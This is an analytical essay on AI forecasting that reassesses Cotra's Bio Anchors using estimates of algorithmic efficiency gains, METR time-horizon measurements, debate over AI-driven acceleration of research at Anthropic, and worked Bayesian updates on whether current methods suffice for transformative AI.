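Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by making the models larger. They trained transformers and LSTMs with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. They extended both curves to about 1.3e22 FLOP, typical of training runs in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data multiplied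 it by another 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360, or a little more than a doubling each year.

The result relies on a long extrapolation, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the total a lot. Researchers have spent years learning to train transformers well and much less time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But other estimates of the transformer's contribution also differ as one would expect if its advantage grows with scale. Ho and colleagues credited it with a factor of about seven, or 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, while Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives a factor of 10 to 50 for large models.

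### Why a growing gain breaks the multiplier

A simple example shows what happens when two methods improve at different rates. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and as C^−0.06 with a new one. Measure C in units of the amount of compute at which they perform equally well. To match the new method at C, the old one then needs C^1.2, so the gain from switching is:

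gain = C^1.2 ÷ C = C^0.2

The new method is worse than the old one below the break-even point, ten times as efficient at 100,000 times that point, and a hundred times as efficient at ten billion times. Because its advantage changes with scale, no single number can describe it. Crox mentions this possibility among his caveats, writing that effective compute might behave more like compute raised to a power than compute times a factor.

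The measured rate of progress depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who invent nothing new and train the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year on an exponentially growing budget. The model's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with each larger run. If the baseline is an ordinary transformer, measured progress is zero, because the model is twice as efficient as the baseline every year.

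Cotra's model requires an estimate of progress relative to the methods of 2020, when transformers were already standard. In the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, everything apart from the switch to early transformers improved efficiency about tenfold by 2023, and some of that gain predates 2020. If efficiency had tripled every year, it would have risen by a factor of 27 in three years. Their total leaves out better data and everything developers do after the initial training, so it understates overall progress. Still, a rate measured from 2012 includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which developers can't repeat, so a forecaster who projects that rate forward assumes further inventions of similar importance.

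Slower growth in compute also poses a problem, because it may slow gains in efficiency. Suppose physical compute has grown 4x a year and efficiency 3x, and growth in physical compute then falls to 1.5x a year. If algorithms improve independently of compute, effective compute still grows 4.5x a year and increases by ten orders of magnitude in about 15 years. If the whole gain in efficiency came from larger scale, efficiency growth also falls, to about 1.4x a year. Effective compute then grows only 2.1x a year, and the same increase takes about 32 years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they reconstructed, measured logarithmically, to changes that depend on scale. They conclude that limits on energy, chips or training runs could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

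None of this would have corrected Cotra's 2020 forecast, because compute kept growing. As long as that continues, a multiplier fitted to recent frontier models may predict the next few years quite well, even if it misdescribes the cause.

### Improvements that save no training compute

Some improvements hardly register as savings in training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long inputs. The original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but long texts needed so much memory that the chips were idle nearly all the time. A change in 2019 reduced the memory needed but made the model somewhat worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. As a result, a model can now work on a whole book or a large program. A measure based on how much compute it takes to predict short passages would miss most of this benefit.

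Reasoning at run time is a more important case. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to models that reason at length before they answer improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have. This gain replaces extra compute in training, which happens once, with extra compute for every answer. A forecaster who entered it only as one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress would leave out that added compute.

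Suppose a model takes 1e26 FLOP to train and extra reasoning adds 2e15 FLOP to each answer. The alternative, a training run ten times as large, would take another 9e26 FLOP. Extra reasoning uses less compute than the larger run for the first 450 billion answers, ignoring the additional compute needed to run the larger model. It would therefore save a lot of compute on a few thousand difficult research problems, but it may not save any if AI does a large share of the world's work every day.

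*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that this change is what Yudkowsky had in mind when he said that new methods would overtake Cotra's calculations. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before, so training compute alone would not explain the improvement. One commenter replied that reasoning had saved perhaps two years but would not go on saving time at that rate, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. He considered it a small correction compared with the many orders of magnitude gained by scaling up training. If reasoning gave a tenfold gain, as estimated, he is right about its size so far, because effective compute grows by a factor of about 11 a year and a tenfold gain is therefore worth about a year.

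A method that does something the old ones could never do is harder to include in the estimate. Cotra distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs, which would bring the difficulty of training a transformative model down from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to feasible. A multiplier can represent the drop from astronomically large but not from impossible, because there is no ratio to calculate if the old methods would never work. "Contra Alexander's half-defence" similarly argues that when a rough estimate multiplies five factors, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is usually wrong by less than a factor of five, but if one factor is wrong by infinity, so is the product.

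So a good record of predicting algorithmic progress doesn't show that current methods are enough to produce transformative AI, because developers could cut the compute that language models need by a factor of ten every year without making any transformative.

### Compute as an input to finding new methods

Compute can still be informative if current methods fail, because researchers use it to look for better ones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that progress in Davidson's model, and in Epoch AI's similar GATE model, depends on how many research tasks AI can automate and on the compute available for experiments and for running the AI systems that do the research.

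In the version Crox used, each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. To reproduce a threefold yearly gain, he assumed that inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Inputs are both researchers and compute for experiments, and the results depend heavily on their relative importance. Suppose the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold a year and compute for experiments grows fourfold. If the two matter equally, so that inputs are the square root of their product, efficiency improves about 3.1-fold a year, but only 1.3-fold if compute stops growing. If compute has a weight of only 10%, efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year while compute grows and 1.6-fold if it stops growing.

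The evidence on this weight is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so researchers who can't afford large experiments might discard it. In support of this, Epoch AI reports that some such inventions gave little benefit or made performance worse in its own tests.

However, Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They also note that many of the innovations they tested came from papers whose experiments were only slightly larger than their own. A careful researcher can compare the slopes of two methods' scaling curves using only small models, although it helps to know in advance which methods to compare.

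Epoch AI's discussion of whether capabilities can advance with frozen compute cites DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company that export controls had cut off from the best chips. The final training run took about 2.8 million hours of processor time on a weaker chip, little for a frontier model. This shows that a developer short of compute can find, or at least adopt, large efficiency gains. It is weaker evidence that such a developer can discover them itself, because the figure excludes the experiments before the final run and DeepSeek could build on methods that others had published.

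If experiments matter, a forecaster who thinks current methods will fail should still care how fast compute is growing. Suppose each tenfold increase in the compute used for research has a 10% chance of finding a method that works. If that compute grows fourfold a year, there will be about six such increases in ten years, giving a 47% chance of success. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, the chance is 17%. The 10% is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real probability. The calculation uses Cotra's projection of how much compute people will have, but not her estimate of how much training will require.

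### Byrnes's cheaper method

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that either use of compute is the right guide. He thinks human-level AI will come from a different learning method, closer to the brain's, and will need far less compute than language models do.

By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 1e24 FLOP by the age of 32. Crox estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 3e25, thirty times as much. Enough compute for a method that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore have been available years ago, and Cotra's thousandfold adjustment to the lifetime anchor would not apply to it. The arrival of transformative AI would then depend on when somebody has the right idea, and the growth of data centres would be of little use in predicting that.

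Byrnes's view is compatible with everything Gundlach and colleagues measured. They studied how the compute needed to train language models fell, which is not evidence about how much compute other kinds of AI would need. The brain is also good evidence that efficient learning is possible, although developers would have to supply whatever structure evolution has already given a newborn.

A method that uses little compute might still take a lot of compute to find. If researchers had to try 10,000 designs and train each for the equivalent of a human childhood, at about 1e24 FLOP per design, the search would take 1e28 FLOP, about 30,000 times the training compute of GPT-3. In that case, the growth of compute since 2020 has made researchers much more likely to find Byrnes's method. If a few experiments on something the size of a mouse's brain would be enough to recognise the right design, compute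 has not been the obstacle for a long time, and slower growth in data centres would do little to delay the discovery.

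## What the record since 2020 says about the assumption

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a prediction in 2021 that later models could test. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he imagined scaling up the exact GPT architecture to Cotra's estimate for a human-sized model and training it with the gradient descent of the time. He mostly suspected that its loss would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". It might behave as he expected GPT-4 to behave, but not much better. (OpenAI released the real GPT-4 in March 2023.)

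Nobody has run this exact experiment, because Cotra's human-sized model has 3e14 parameters, far more than any known model. But if the ceiling were that low, extra compute would soon have stopped reducing the loss of smaller models. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on Bio Anchors reports that the scaling laws have mostly held.

In a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky allows that deep learning might remain the leading method "right up until the end of the world", but only if the world ended before 2030. He set too low a limit on what deep learning could do, but his broader expectation that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra's median has held up better.

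### How far models have come

A falling loss doesn't establish that models can do more, so forecasters also need measures of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, runs each model several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to human completion time. Cotra's horizon length is a different quantity that concerns feedback during training.

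Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon at 80% reliability rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. By May 2026, the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the task length doubles about every 3.6 months.

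Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so these rates would mean a doubling every 4.3 or 3.7 months, close to the rate in METR's update. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

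Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a proper unit. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one point on a benchmark may be a large improvement at some scores and a small one at others. This makes it hard to say whether progress is speeding up. Yudkowsky's prediction of a ceiling still fails, because testing it only requires deciding whether later models are far better than GPT-3, and they are on every such measure.

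### What the task lengths leave out

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. The human completion times come from people who are skilled but new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be faster. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It therefore warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

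The measurements can also rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the models it discussed, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's time horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has said that it trains its coding models for such skills.

The November update includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

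AI companies' records of their own work suggest much shorter task lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A 50% success rate therefore corresponds to roughly two to four hours of work, less than a tenth of the 40-hour week given in reports of METR's update. At 80% success, Naam puts the task length at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

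The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Success rates also range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. But these records cover the kind of work AI would have to take over to speed up research. They support the claim that models keep improving and weaken the claim that a month's work is only two or three doublings away.

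### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and tools

GPT-3 learned almost entirely by predicting text, which developers now call pre-training. Later models' abilities also come from several other things, so not all of their progress is evidence for the same hypothesis.

Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024, at about the time developers released the first reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the increase in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and recovery from mistakes, and also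 to better reasoning and use of tools.

These gains only partly support the claim that text prediction alone would produce transformative AI. If a bigger GPT-3 would have done equally well, developers would have had less reason to add reinforcement learning. They might still have added it because it cost less than a bigger model, so their choice is weak evidence against the claim. But the gains as a whole support a hypothesis that allows for a few years of work on the methods of 2020.

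Reinforcement learning also affects the estimate of training compute. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every word, but in reinforcement learning on a long task, it may get feedback only once after thousands of words and many actions. In Cotra's formula, that means a longer horizon and more compute. One commenter on the forum LessWrong estimates that current reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than pre-training. Cotra's compute estimate stays near the short-horizon anchor if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, but moves towards the medium or long anchor if developers can only teach judgement by letting models finish long projects. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that these skills have carried over only partly so far.

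Tools make it even harder to tell how much progress came from scaling. When a model writes a program to do a calculation, ordinary software computes the answer. The result is still partly due to training, because the model had to learn when and how to use the software, but extrapolating the model's loss would not have predicted how much access to a computer would help.

### Whether compute caused the progress

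Compute, spending and the number of researchers have all grown alongside the length of tasks that models can do (their "time horizon"), so the historical trend can't show which of them lengthened it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms. Because compute and time horizons have both grown at steady exponential rates, their model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the first would halve the second. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they find that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. The result shows how much could depend on compute, but it can't confirm that compute drives algorithmic progress, because the model assumes that it does.

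METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic's development work in 2026 and spent 11 weeks examining it. They found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

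Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. In his model, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

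Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's researchers say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

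Whichever explanation is right, something other than faster growth in training compute sped up progress at Anthropic. But training compute was still growing at its earlier rate, so this doesn't show that progress would have continued without that growth. And if compute for experiments matters as much as Tadepalli's model implies, rapid progress could come more from having plenty of compute to find new methods than from using known methods at larger scale.

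### The dispute over Bio Anchors in hindsight

In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that Cotra got the hard parts right. Progress since 2020 came from more compute and from algorithms whose benefits forecasters could express as a multiple of compute. He sees two breaks in the trends, one in the growth of training runs around 2010, before Cotra wrote, and one in time horizons around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning at run time. He doesn't think the second was the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

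Alexander also thinks Cotra's anchors roughly match how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go. He says the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the forecast would barely have changed if she had used only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He thinks her forecast date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

In a reply on LessWrong, one critic argues that estimating the compute required was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. He notes that Kokotajlo praised her framework but replaced her estimate of that requirement with his own. The critic also rejects the defence that the extreme anchors cancel out because, he says, nobody would trust the middle of an economist's forecast just because it balanced a catastrophe against an impossible boom.

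He is right about the averaging. If removing the extreme anchors leaves the median unchanged, the median doesn't depend on them, and the remaining anchor still needs its own support. But his claim that the requirement was wrong goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has trained a transformative model. Forecasters can check the predicted growth rate, which was much too low.

Suppose effective compute was about 1e29 FLOP in 2025, measured with the methods of 2020, and keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year. It would reach roughly 1e32 in 2028. If transformative AI arrived then, Cotra's median requirement of about 1e35 would have been up to three orders of magnitude too high. That error is large for a single estimate but moderate for a distribution that covers 22 orders of magnitude. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2035, at the same rate of growth, her median would have been too low.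 The forecast growth rate was wrong in either case, but we can't yet judge the estimate of the requirement.

Alexander makes a weaker argument when he says that METR's results rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds because models can already do tasks that take hours. He treats METR's time horizon as if it were Cotra's horizon length. Under her short-horizon anchor, a model trained on quick feedback can still carry out long tasks. Success on longer tasks is therefore no evidence against the anchor, and might support it if the skills came from short training tasks. Using as much compute as the anchor requires without getting a transformative model does count against it.

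Alexander describes Yudkowsky as arguing that AI would come early because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would invent something better before the 2050s. Alexander thinks the first possibility has come true so far. On that reading, Yudkowsky was closer about the date, but Cotra was closer about the method, which matters more for the version of the scaling hypothesis that estimates how much compute is needed.

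### What sceptics now doubt

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. This is much more pessimistic than Cotra's 90%, but the question didn't specify an amount of compute or define current approaches. Some respondents may have been thinking of the next few training runs, and others of what is possible in principle. People who expected developers to switch to a better method could also have answered "unlikely" while accepting that the old one would work with an enormous amount of compute. The survey is good evidence that only a minority of respondents were confident in scaling, but it doesn't help much in assessing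 any particular FLOP range.

Individual sceptics make more specific claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. He thinks AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2022 position paper that scaling is not enough, and that AI should learn a model of the physical world and use it to plan. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that an "age of scaling" had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He considers it a fundamental problem that models generalise much worse than people.

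Progress since 2022 is strong evidence against a wall near the level of that year's models. It is weaker evidence against Marcus's proposed remedy, because an agent that writes and runs programs combines a network with explicit symbols, even though developers didn't design the network around them. It also doesn't refute LeCun, because success at programming doesn't test understanding of the physical world.

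Sutskever's complaint fits the recent results best. Models have improved most where computers can check the answers, and they still do badly at designing evaluations. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's review of OpenAI's latest model, describes a system that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, and more varied training might solve the problem without a new method. In the same interview, Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years, so his doubts lower the probability of the route version much more than that of transformative AI.

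### Renewing the correction for levels already reached

Cotra lowered the probability of requirements that companies could already have met by 2020. A forecaster can now repeat this step with larger training runs. The largest published estimate for a training run by September 2025 was about 5e26 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for five years, the gain is 3^5, or 243, and effective compute was:

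5e26 × 243 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms

This is between the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 and the short-horizon median of 1e31. The world economy has not begun to grow ten times faster, so a requirement well below 1e29 now looks unlikely.

This estimate of the effect on the weights assumes that each anchor's probability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 4.5 orders of magnitude. With that spread, Cotra's original correction removes about 33% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and 3% of the genome anchor's, close to the losses she reports. Moving her correction up by six orders of magnitude would rule out requirements below 1e29 and leave those above 1e33 untouched. Each anchor's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the fraction of its remaining probability that survives this change, rescaled so that the weights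 add up to 100%.

| Case | Weight in 2020 | Fraction that survives | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 0.29 | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 0.55 | 14% |
| Genome | 10% | 0.73 | 9% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 0.79 | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 0.94 | 18% |
| Evolution | 10% | 0.98 | 13% |
| None of these | 10% | 1 | 13% |

The lifetime and short-horizon anchors lose the most probability. The probability of the version that specifies a compute range, up to the top of the evolution anchor, falls only from 90% to 87%. Six orders of magnitude of compute without transformative AI are modest evidence against that version, because most of its range lies higher.

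These figures are illustrative, because Cotra's own distributions have different shapes and the threefold gain may include the switch to transformers, which happened before 2020. If algorithms improved only tenfold over the five years, effective compute was about 5e27 and the residual is 12% instead of 13%. Larger training runs since September 2025 would raise the residual slightly. A transformative model might also already exist but not have had time to affect the economy, which is one reason to lower the probabilities gradually instead of cutting them off at 1e29.

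### An update with two meanings of "current methods"

The correction uses only the fact that transformative AI has not arrived. The way models improved is further evidence, and its effect depends on which methods the hypothesis covers. Consider three possibilities, each for an amount of compute within Cotra's range:

- **Text prediction is enough.** A model trained as GPT-3 was would become transformative.
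- **The wider package is enough.** Text prediction alone would fall short, but adding reinforcement learning, reasoning at run time and tools would make up the difference.
- **Neither is enough.** Performance levels off before it becomes transformative.

Suppose a forecaster starts with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The 50% matches Lin's doubt about whether known architectures would work, and the split of the rest is invented. The forecaster then learns that performance has not levelled off, and that it rose faster once developers added reinforcement learning and reasoning.

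In the first two cases, where either kind of training is enough, performance should keep rising, so the probability of seeing no ceiling so far is one. If neither is enough, the ceiling might still lie ahead. GPT-3 used 1e23 FLOP and the evolution anchor is 1e41, a gap of 18 orders of magnitude, and developers have covered about six of them. If the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, there was a two in three chance that nobody would have reached it yet. That chance falls to one in two if a quarter of the probability goes to a ceiling just above GPT-3, where Yudkowsky expected it, and the rest is spread evenly.

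The example also uses judgement to assign the acceleration after 2024 a probability of 0.4 if text prediction is enough, 0.7 if the wider package is needed and enough, and 0.5 if neither is enough. The 0.4 is lowest because adding reinforcement learning should have made less difference if text prediction was already on course to succeed.

With the one in two chance, multiplying each starting probability by its likelihoods gives:

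- Text prediction is enough: 0.2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.08
- The wider package is enough: 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.21
- Neither is enough: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

These add up to 0.415. Dividing each by the total gives new probabilities of 19%, 51% and 30%. If "current methods" include the wider package, the probability that they are enough rises from 50% to 70%. If they include only text prediction, it slips from 20% to 19%. Different expectations about the ceiling change the first result more than the second:

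| Where the forecaster expected a ceiling, if there was one | Chance of not having reached it | Wider package included | Text prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere in the range | 2/3 | 64% | 18% |
| A quarter of the probability just above GPT-3 | 1/2 | 70% | 19% |
| Half of the probability just above GPT-3 | 1/3 | 78% | 21% |

A sceptic who had expected an early ceiling should therefore change their mind more than one who had no idea where the ceiling would be. A forecaster who starts with 87% on the wider package and the same ratio between the first two cases ends at 94%. Their probability for text prediction alone falls from 35% to 26%.

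Cotra's definition allows a few years of work on the methods of 2020, and she described most of the wider package in advance, so the higher figures are the right ones for the version whose compute she estimated. They would not cover the possibility that models turned out to need a new kind of memory or a learning algorithm that generalised as well as a person. The probability and the compute estimate it multiplies must also refer to the same method. The Direct Approach's figure of about 1e31 FLOP is for text prediction alone, so combining it with the 70% would pair a compute estimate for one method with the probability that a different method works.
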